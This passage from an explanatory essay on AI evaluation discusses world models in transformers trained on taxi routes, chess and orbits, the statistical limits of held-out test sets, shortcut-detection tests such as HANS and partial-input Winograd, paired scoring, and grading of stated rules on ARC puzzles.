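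Each compression trial used up to five further statements and failed if there was a disagreement on any of them. If the disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would correspond to disagreement on about 27% of statements. That rate is too high for a system that fully understands three seats, but much lower than one might first assume from the score. These models are also several generations old.

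### A good map and a lost driver

A taxi model can produce an impossible turn because its internal map is wrong or because it has lost track of its location, and the routes alone don't show which. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore looked inside the random-walk taxi model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average. They then used the resulting patterns to identify the taxi's location on new rides, and were correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

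A model might contain such information without using it, so Beckmann and colleagues also edited the model's internal activity. They picked moments when the taxi was one turn from its destination and replaced the pattern for its actual intersection with the pattern for another, from which a different turn would reach the same destination. The model then chose the turn that was correct from the new position in 93% of 200 test cases. When they used the pattern of a random intersection instead, it chose that turn in 8%. They also recovered street connections from the model's activity at an intersection and a legal turn, identifying the right next intersection 89% of the time.

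They trace the illegal turns to overlap between these patterns. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal activity. When the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model picks a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. The signal gets especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1% of the training data, but 5.4% of the test used to reconstruct the map.

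The compression test is supposed to detect a model that represents one place as two, but a model can also score low because it gets lost later on a difficult ride. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the model internally represented the right intersection after both routes. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still represented the right position after both routes in 99.8% of cases.

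To test whether the weak signal was the obstacle, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success in the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This is good evidence that the map is usable. But the experimenters supplied the model's correct position, which is a large part of the task, and nearly a third of the pairs still failed.

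By the working definition of understanding, the random-walk model follows the structure of the streets on familiar kinds of rides but not on unusually long ones. The defence doesn't apply to the other two taxi models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 13% and 17% of intersections in those models, so the internal evidence is consistent with their poor scores.

More training might also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance on the taxi benchmark generally doesn't settle after one pass through the data, and the original random-walk model got only one. The paper's method also trains a model to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues tested a model trained this way and found that 97% of its rides stayed on real streets, compared with 91.5% for the original, but the model's compression score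 was only 0.56.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds better compression when a model learns to predict several moves at once. The paper counts the fraction of continuations that pass, rather than failing a whole pair for one mistake, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

### Looking for the illegal move

Random sampling can miss failures that an opponent would find. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and had each play against a program that picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. This test needs no threshold for what a model allows, because it checks only whether the model's top choice is legal.

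The models trained on the larger datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. But against the program, a model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games, and a model trained on 16 million human games did so in a little under 40%.

That seems to contradict the taxi and Othello results, where random or synthetic data worked better. Part of the explanation may be that the human-trained model favours sensible moves, which lead to positions like those in its training data. When the games began with 60 random moves, its failure rate rose to 86%. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that random games are always better training data.

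It also weakens the evidence from Othello a little. The most demanding detours in that experiment forced the model's least likely legal move, and Balogh and Jelasity found that this strategy was about as effective as playing at random. The detours therefore don't show that the synthetic Othello model would withstand an opponent looking for its mistakes.

A single illegal move proves that a model's grasp of the rules is imperfect, but not that it has no grasp of them. The models receive only a list of moves, like a person playing blindfold, and even a good blindfold player may lose track of a piece. But many of the models, especially those trained to predict all legal moves at once, suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. This failure is more telling, because the rules of chess don't change with the length of the game.

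Balogh and Jelasity could also read the board from the last layer of their models, but in most of the models that board had little influence on the next move. When a model made an illegal move, the board read from it often showed that the move was illegal. The editing experiment therefore matters a lot for the taxi model, because without it we couldn't rule out that an accurate internal map had just as little influence on the taxi's turns.

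### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Unlike the Connect-4 program, it was clearly not guessing, since its average squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule which assumes that the planets stay where they are.

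Vafa and colleagues based their test on Wolpert's theorem, which implies that each learner favours some target functions over others. Those preferences should show when the learner has to generalize from a few examples, so they trained copies of the model on many small artificial datasets in which the right answer depended only on the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

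They also trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers instead gave the true states to a simple method, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

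A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most of the predictions were poor. But the instructions didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and the experiment covered only five solar systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well these models can apply Newton's law when asked to.

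The same study offers an explanation of what next-move training teaches. Models trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if those boards had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained the models further to reproduce the board, they often got some of the discs wrong but the legal moves right, and a model needs only the legal moves for a perfect next-move score.

Yet earlier training on Othello did teach the transformer something about the board. After further training to tell which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training. The taxi model has an accurate map and also groups intersections by their legal turns, so this kind of grouping doesn't rule out more detailed knowledge.

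*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's failure to learn the law of gravity partly to how its data was encoded. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol. To an untrained model, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones. The model had to learn which bins were close together, and its internal map of space was still rough after training. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

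Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What their model learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, they could read the shape of the ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the force only approximately (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less accurately.

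Newton's law requires two positions, since the current and previous positions determine the next one over short time steps. The researchers therefore gave the model a strong hint. They also used simpler simulations, with a single planet and a sun of fixed strength, and looked for the force inside the model instead of testing whether it would apply the force to a new task. Their result is a good explanation of why the original model failed, but weaker evidence that the new one could use gravity as Newton did.

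The model that relied on ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points. A tester who compared the models by average prediction error would prefer the one that represents force less accurately.

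## Held-out test sets that share the training data's shortcuts

Researchers usually measure next-move accuracy and prediction error on a held-out test set. The average score has a precise statistical guarantee only for items from the same source as the test set, so it can't reveal a shortcut that works throughout that source.

### What a held-out average guarantees

Suppose a tester draws n items independently from some source, such as a large pool of exam questions, and a model averages Â on them. Let A be the model's true average over the whole source. If every item's score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the two can be far apart:

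P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 10,000 items, this gives √(3.689 / 20,000) = 0.0136, so the measured average lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. The margin grows to 4.3 points with 1,000 items and 13.6 points with 100.

The inequality holds regardless of how the model works or how hard the items are, but the developer must finish the model before seeing the items. On a two-option test with 10,000 items, even a score of 52% rules out blind guessing. If a developer compares 1,000 finished models on those items, the margin that covers all of them at once is 2.3 points.

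*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of check as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same source. The contract doesn't cover other sources, such as a second town where the red signposts point the wrong way.

It can also be hard to tell which source a new case belongs to. Queloz and Beckmann consider whether the doctor with the puzzling patient could check the model's record on similar cases. But which cases are similar depends on the cause of the disease, which is what she wants the model to find.

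A held-out test rules out pure memorisation, because a table of training items has no answers to new ones, but only if none of the test items leaked into the training data. If a share q of them leaked and the model memorised those, its expected score is q + (1 − q)A, where A is its average on the rest. For example, if 20% of the items leaked and the model guesses between two options on the rest, its expected score is 60%. Hoeffding's inequality can't correct for this, because the leaked items aren't a fair sample of what the model would face later.

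Test questions leaking into training data is a serious risk for models that learn from large parts of the web. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Back to Square One* that the training data of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, included some questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test. A typical question asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." There are two options, so random guessing gets about 50% right. Each sentence has a twin in which one changed word reverses the answer. Changing "large" to "small", for example, makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy.

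Levesque and colleagues tried to choose words that wouldn't give the answer away through simple associations. Trophies and suitcases can both be small, for example, so the word "small" doesn't point to either one. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, asking what "it" refers to would be a bad question, since a system could answer correctly just by associating racecars with speed.

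To check whether such shortcuts remained, Elazar and colleagues made the sentences nonsensical. In one version they deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. People couldn't properly solve these questions, so a model without shortcuts should score about 50%.

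The model was RoBERTa-large, from 2019, which they had trained further on WinoGrande, a collection of about 40,000 similar questions by crowdworkers.

| Sentences | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.7% | 71.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7% | 53.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 53.1% |

Fewer than 1% of blind guessers would do as well as RoBERTa did on the nonsensical Winograd sentences, but its 53.1% on WinoGrande could plausibly be luck.

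An earlier group had screened the Winograd sentences by hand and found 37 with obvious associations. In one, Sam is walking with crutches and "they" should be unnecessary in a month, which fits crutches better than ankles. Even after those sentences were removed, RoBERTa scored 58% to 60% on the nonsensical versions, so the screening had missed some shortcuts.

Memorisation may explain a few of the right answers. RoBERTa solved both trophy sentences in both nonsensical versions, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening by random guessing. Elazar and colleagues suspect this popular example was in its training data.

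The experiment is good evidence that RoBERTa could answer some questions from fragments, but it doesn't establish that RoBERTa answered the complete sentences that way. RoBERTa scored about 25 points higher on complete sentences than its best score on fragments. Elazar and colleagues attribute much of that success to facts RoBERTa picked up from WinoGrande. For example, a training question about a steel property and a wooden one could teach a model that steel is hard, which helps with a Winograd question about a steel ball crashing through a table. They doubt that it would teach the model anything about styrofoam. But people learn facts from examples too, so this is a better argument against broad common sense than against any understanding.

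### Current models without the picture

Testers now use the same method on models that process images, by removing the picture and counting how many answers are still right. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that models could answer many of the questions in early image question sets from language alone. Researchers responded with more balanced sets in 2017, but a 2024 audit found that models could still solve a substantial fraction of items in popular benchmarks without the image.

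*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) largely avoids this problem. The benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 522 tasks about images and videos. The model scored 53.6% when it could see the media and 6.6% when it could not. In three attempts at each task without the media, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times, which suggests luck more than a stable set of shortcuts. In one case, it correctly guessed without the media that a hockey puck had passed a player on his left side, but it got the same question wrong in all three attempts with the media.

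A few questions gave away the answer. One asked what process had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence showed this. Without the picture, GPT-6 Astra answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow, and the evidence it made up, uprooted trees and broken logs, happened to match.

On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, open models scored 34 to 61 points lower on the basic questions when the image was missing. Both benchmarks are designed to require the image. They are evidence that testers can remove most text shortcuts, but not that current models have stopped using the shortcuts that remain available elsewhere.

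Results on other question sets need careful comparison with chance. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,751 questions without the images. For 46% of the questions, at least one model was right. That figure may overstate how many questions have shortcuts, because five models have five chances to guess each answer correctly.

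| Question format | At least one of five models right | Expected from five blind guessers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes or no | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open-ended | 17.5% | no chance level |

The models did worse than independent guessers on the first two formats, perhaps because they sometimes declined to answer or made the same mistakes. So those rows aren't evidence of shortcuts. The 17.5% on open-ended questions is more suspicious, because those answers are usually much harder to guess.

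Shortcuts still help on some multiple-choice exams. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, examined 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly without the image. In some, the text already contained the decisive facts. In others, a model could eliminate options or work out the answer from the numerical form of the options. Working out an answer from the text is legitimate, but it gives little evidence of whether the model can read a diagram.

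*MIRAGE* (2026) compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 questions without their images. On all three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored higher when the researchers just asked the questions than when they said the images were missing and told it to guess. They infer that the model normally uses patterns in the questions that people can't easily detect. That is possible, but being told to guess could also make a model reason differently or less carefully.

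Another test removes the question and leaves the answer options. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes this condition because researchers found in 2024 that language models could do quite well from the options alone. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) also removes both the image and the question, so the model has to pick whichever option seems most plausible.

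The old failure therefore persists, but how much it matters depends on the benchmark. For models that know a lot about the world, the score without the image is a useful chance level. RoBERTa's 60% score on nonsense doesn't justify subtracting 60% from every current model's score.

### A shortcut with very few counterexamples

Removing part of the input can't detect a shortcut that compares two parts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied such a shortcut in *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether a first sentence implies a second. They suspected that models just checked whether all the words in the second sentence also appeared in the first.

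A model can guess that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains all the words of the second. This gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". The guess is wrong if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't imply the second sentence.

The models had learned from MNLI, which has 392,702 training examples. The shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 of them and the wrong answer in 261. A model that failed on all 261 would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. If a held-out set of 10,000 examples has the same mix, that loss is about a twentieth of the margin of error.

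McCoy and colleagues therefore built a separate test, HANS, from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The first sentence implies the second in half of the examples, but a model that uses the shortcut labels all of them "implied". HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its words, which wrongly gives "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The other is to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause within it, which wrongly gives "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

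BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MNLI. Its results on HANS were very different:

| Shortcut | Accuracy when the sentence is implied | Accuracy when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% |

These six BERT results average 55%, close to the 50% chance level. An older model that ignores word order averaged 50% by labeling nearly every example "implied". A tester who saw only the averages might conclude that both models were guessing, when both were following a rule quite consistently.

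BERT dates from 2018, so its scores shouldn't be used to describe current models. But other held-out sets can also contain so few counterexamples to a shortcut that a model can fail all of them without noticeably lowering its average score.

### Equal scores from the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out examples. On HANS items that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

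Comparing the copies' results on each held-out example wouldn't have helped much more than comparing their average scores, because any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of those examples on average. To tell the copies apart, a tester needed kinds of examples that the held-out set barely contained.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance, even when the data and the type of model stay the same. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 if β is 0.5 and D is 5, but also if β is 0.4 and D is 10.

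Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But their predictions diverge as the epidemic runs out of people to infect. The first predicts that 23% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts 40%. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, two forecasts that fit the same early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

They found the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the photos, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

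Some shortcuts have a different cause from underspecification. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and one diagnostic model relied on those marks. The marks may reflect information that the rest of the photo lacks, so a model that ignores them would get a lower held-out score, and training another copy wouldn't fix that. With underspecification, a model without the shortcut could score just as well, but the developer can't be sure that training will produce it.

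D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check for specific behaviour that the held-out average doesn't guarantee. For instance, a tester can report results separately for each group of patients or use photos from another kind of camera. D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average over altered items can hide detailed patterns too. Comparing each item directly with its altered version can avoid some of this.

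### What pairs add to an average

Suppose every item has two options and a twin with the opposite answer. Let a be the share of pairs in which a system gets both answers right, b the share with exactly one right, and c the share with none right. Its average over single items is A = a + b/2. Since a + b + c = 1,

a = 2A − 1 + c

The share c can't be negative, so a is at least 2A − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The value of a also can't exceed A.

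| Average on single items | Lowest possible share of pairs solved | Highest possible share of pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% |

All three systems average 50% on the junctions with twins, but the share of pairs in which they get both junctions right ranges from 0% for always "left" to 25% for the coin-flipper and 50% for the half-master. This is the full range possible at that average. Scoring by pairs is most informative when the average is near 50%, because at 90% the possible range is only ten points wide.

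RoBERTa answered 89.7% of the complete Winograd sentences correctly and got both sentences right in 79.4% of the pairs, the lowest share possible with that average. It therefore never got both sentences in a pair wrong. In every pair it failed, it gave the same answer to both sentences, despite the changed word that reverses the meaning.

Scoring items in pairs also removed part of the apparent success on nonsensical inputs. After the hand screening, RoBERTa got 59.9% of the single items right when it saw only the part with the pronoun, but it solved exactly 25% of the pairs, the rate expected from random guessing. When the researchers deleted the candidates instead, it still solved 34% of the pairs. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut that works for both twins gets full credit.

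A low pair score can also hide some knowledge. Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa without the WinoGrande training. They replaced the pronoun with the right answer and hid the last word, so the model had to choose between two words such as "large" and "small". On WinoGrande questions in this form, RoBERTa got 54.9% of single items right but solved only 12.5% of the pairs. They call such results random, but random guessing would solve about 25% of the pairs. RoBERTa more likely preferred the same word in both sentences of a pair.

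A model might give "large" a probability of 80% for the trophy and 60% for the suitcase. It would pick "large" both times and fail the pair, even though it correctly gives "large" a lower probability for the suitcase. A pair score requires the difference between the twins to change the model's answer, which is stricter than requiring it to change the probabilities.

Paired tests also have to be larger to reach the same precision. The two items in a pair aren't independent, so n in Hoeffding's inequality has to be the number of pairs. With 10,000 items in 5,000 pairs, the margin of error is 1.9 points, compared with 1.4 for 10,000 independent items.

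### Safe for one board, unsafe for another

Some current benchmarks include pairs from the start. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested whether language models can judge if an operation is safe for a particular development board, a small circuit board for building and testing electronics. For example, a 9-volt supply is safe for an Arduino Due, which accepts 6 to 16 volts at the relevant pin, but not for an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010, whose limit is 5.5 volts.

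The benchmark has 298 items, and a model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient info". Always answering "unsafe" would score 48.3%. Of the six small open-weight models Yang and colleagues tested, Gemma-3-12B did best, with 69.1%. For that result, the prompt included the board's limits and asked for a four-step explanation.

| Type of pair | Single items right | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup on two boards | 26 of 32 (81%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
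| 5% below and 5% above a limit | 19 of 30 (63%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |

On the items near a limit, Gemma-3-12B answered 19 of 30 correctly (63%) but solved only 4 of the 15 pairs (27%), the fewest possible with 19 right answers. Choosing "safe" or "unsafe" by coin flip would solve almost the same share of pairs on average, 25%, while getting only half the single items right. Fifteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but 63% clearly gives a misleading impression of how well the model compared the value with the limit.

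Under the same conditions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 49.3%, almost the same as the program that always outputs "unsafe". It caught 84% of the clear violations but accepted only 26% of the setups that were well within the limits. It recognised none of the 41 items that lacked a necessary detail, compared with eight for Gemma-3-12B.

These small models are much weaker than the best current ones. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to check the benchmark, it independently gave the expected answer to 209 of 220 items. This check was quality control rather than a proper test, but it suggests stronger models would score far higher.

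### When altered items are unfair

A developer could object that the model wasn't built for altered items. Failing to recognise heavily pixelated photos is a poor reason to reject a model that will only be used on sharp ones. D'Amour and colleagues' idea of a contract helps answer this objection, because the tester has to state the expected behaviour first. If a hospital plans to use an eye-disease model with several kinds of camera, a camera that wasn't in the training data is a fair test. D'Amour and colleagues found that the performance of ten nearly identical eye-disease models varied more on such a camera than on the standard test set.

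Nonsensical Winograd sentences don't need this defence, because nobody expects a model to solve them. They are used to test the original questions for shortcuts, and a high score is evidence that the shortcuts exist.

McCoy and colleagues anticipated several objections to HANS. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant kind of sentence, and chose nouns that made the sentences plausible. They also merged MNLI's "contradiction" and "neutral" labels because the choice between them can be unclear. For example, if a judge helped an actor, the actor may also have helped the judge.

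HANS was harder than MNLI for crowdworkers, who got 76% right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the second sentence was implied (75%) or not (77%), so general difficulty would not explain why BERT was nearly perfect on one half and nearly always wrong on the other.

McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to it, BERT scored 100% on HANS and slightly improved on MNLI. This supports the view that a model with BERT's design could learn the task from better examples, but the version trained only on MNLI had still learned the shortcut.

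The perfect score should also be read with care, because HANS was now an ordinary held-out set, with new sentences from the same templates as the training data. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some templates out of the training data and tested BERT on those. On one of them, in which the second sentence wrongly takes its subject from inside a relative clause, accuracy rose from 1% to 93%. But on passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, as "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The added examples still included passive sentences that don't imply the second sentence, and BERT had probably learned to reject every passive.

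## Abstract puzzles scored by answer and by stated rule

McCoy and colleagues had to infer BERT's rule from its mistakes. A tester can also ask a solver to state its rule, then grade the rule and the answer separately. Researchers have done this with puzzles modeled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019 to test how well a system can work out a new rule from a few examples.

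### Why blind guessing scores almost nothing

An ARC puzzle has a few demonstrations, each a pair of coloured grids, one from before a change and one from after it. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if the grid's size and every cell are right.

Someone who knows the answer is a 3×3 grid still has only a one in a billion chance of guessing it. Copying the test grid doesn't work either. If a 10×10 puzzle requires changing five cells, the copy has 95% of the cells right but still scores 0. A high average therefore can't come from blind guessing, but it leaves open which rule the solver used.

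Some puzzles have tiny answers, though. If the answer is a single cell in one of the test grid's three colours, guessing among those colours at random is right a third of the time.

### Grading the rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) on ConceptARC, a collection of easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and had to return the finished grid and a rule in words. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from an earlier study in which people solved the same puzzles as images.

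The research team sorted the rules into three classes. An *intended* rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the demonstrations in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them all. One team member classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreements.

To check how reliable the classification was, four people independently classified 192 rules. Each pair agreed on 84.8% of the rules, on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, averaged 0.70. These figures imply that people who assigned the same mix of labels at random would have agreed about half the time.

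With text input, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right in its best setting, compared with 73% for people. Gemini reached 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, although Claude would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

With access to Python, o3 averaged 75.6%, close to people's average, but the scores differed widely on some types of task. o3 got 80% of the counting tasks right, while people got 61%. On tasks that required removing noise from a picture, o3 got 47% right and people got 89%. The answer to a counting task is often a single short row or column, whereas cleaning up a picture requires reproducing a whole grid.

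The models and people differed more in their stated rules than in their average accuracy. In the setting with Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about 28% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. o3's share was 32% in its most accurate setting, which was without Python.

Multiplying the published percentages shows how often each model gave the intended rule across all tasks, including those where it got the grid wrong. All these results are from the setting with Python.

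| Model | Input | Right grid | Intended rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 46% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 57% | 44% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 4% |

With text input, Claude gave the intended rule as often as o3 did, although its grid accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower. Formatting accounts for only four of those points. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times without Python, o3 again got more grids right than Claude (74% versus 61%), but the two gave the intended rule about equally often (60% and 59%).

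When shown the puzzles as images, all three models gave the intended rule more often than the right grid. They had trouble seeing the grids, and often got the dimensions wrong or misplaced an object slightly. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's usable answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it let o3 use image-processing software. A tester who saw only the grid scores would underestimate how many of these puzzles the models had worked out.

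### A right answer from an unintended rule

In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. A person and o3 both gave that rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only digit if there is just one. Claude's rule fits the demonstrations, and Claude got the test grid right.

A few made-up rows show how that can happen. In 3 3 8 3 3, the digit that appears least often, 8, is also in the middle. In 1 4 7, each digit appears once, so Claude's rule returns the second smallest, 4, which is also in the middle. But swapping the first two colours gives 4 1 7, where the middle cell is 1 and Claude's rule still returns 4. Three different colours can be arranged in six ways, and only two of them put the second smallest digit in the middle, so on such rows the rule would do no better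 than picking one of the three colours at random.

More test grids don't always expose an unintended rule. In one puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one below. This rule would have given the right answer on all three test grids. A tester could expose it by putting a plus sign, five cells wide and five high, on top of a 5×5 square. The plus sign fills 36% of its rectangle and the visible part of the square fills 64%, so the rule would wrongly give the plus sign as the bottom shape.

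### When only two answers are plausible

In another puzzle, the solver has to add a cyan line. In the demonstrations, the line runs either along the top or down the right side, depending on whether the coloured shapes are horizontal or vertical. o3 instead based its rule on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. Beger and colleagues point out that a solver who notices the two options, but not what decides between them, will be right about half the time.

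Such a solver has a 50% chance of guessing this puzzle correctly, even though the answer is a whole grid. The official ARC competitions allow two attempts and count a puzzle as solved if either is right, so the solver could submit one line at the top and one on the right and always succeed. The ConceptARC study allowed only one attempt.

More test grids do help here, because someone picking between two options at random gets three grids right with probability 1/8, but ten with probability 1/1,024. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and gave each of 1,600 puzzles ten test grids. They tested models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

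In the remaining 70% of puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B therefore got some grids right and others wrong, averaging about 58% right. A test with one grid per puzzle would have given it credit for more than half of these puzzles. Some of its failures may be slips in applying a good rule rather than signs of a wrong one.

Too few demonstrations can also leave too many possible rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small neural network on the demonstrations alone. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when it had three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58% when it had 24.

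### What a stated rule proves

Several rules often lead to the same grid, so the rule someone used can't always be worked out from their answer. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) looked for programs that would reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles, and typically found several for each answer.

A stated rule can help show how a model reached its answer, provided it describes what the model did. Beger and colleagues found that models' rules matched their grids in more than 90% of cases, whether the grid was right or wrong. The rules were therefore usually connected to the answers, but a model could still find the grid in one way and then write a different rule that fits it, just as a person can recognise a friend from behind and afterwards give the wrong reason.

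Changing how a puzzle is written provides evidence that doesn't depend on the rule the model states. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". The symbols encode the same picture, yet the average accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later model, fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits and may have used numerical shortcuts. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for models to process than rows of digits, which could explain part of the drop.

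Another approach is to make a model use its rule in different ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, did this with 400 puzzles from the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each puzzle, a model had to

- write a program that carries out the rule,
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow it,
- make up a new pair,
- repair a broken pair, and
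- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

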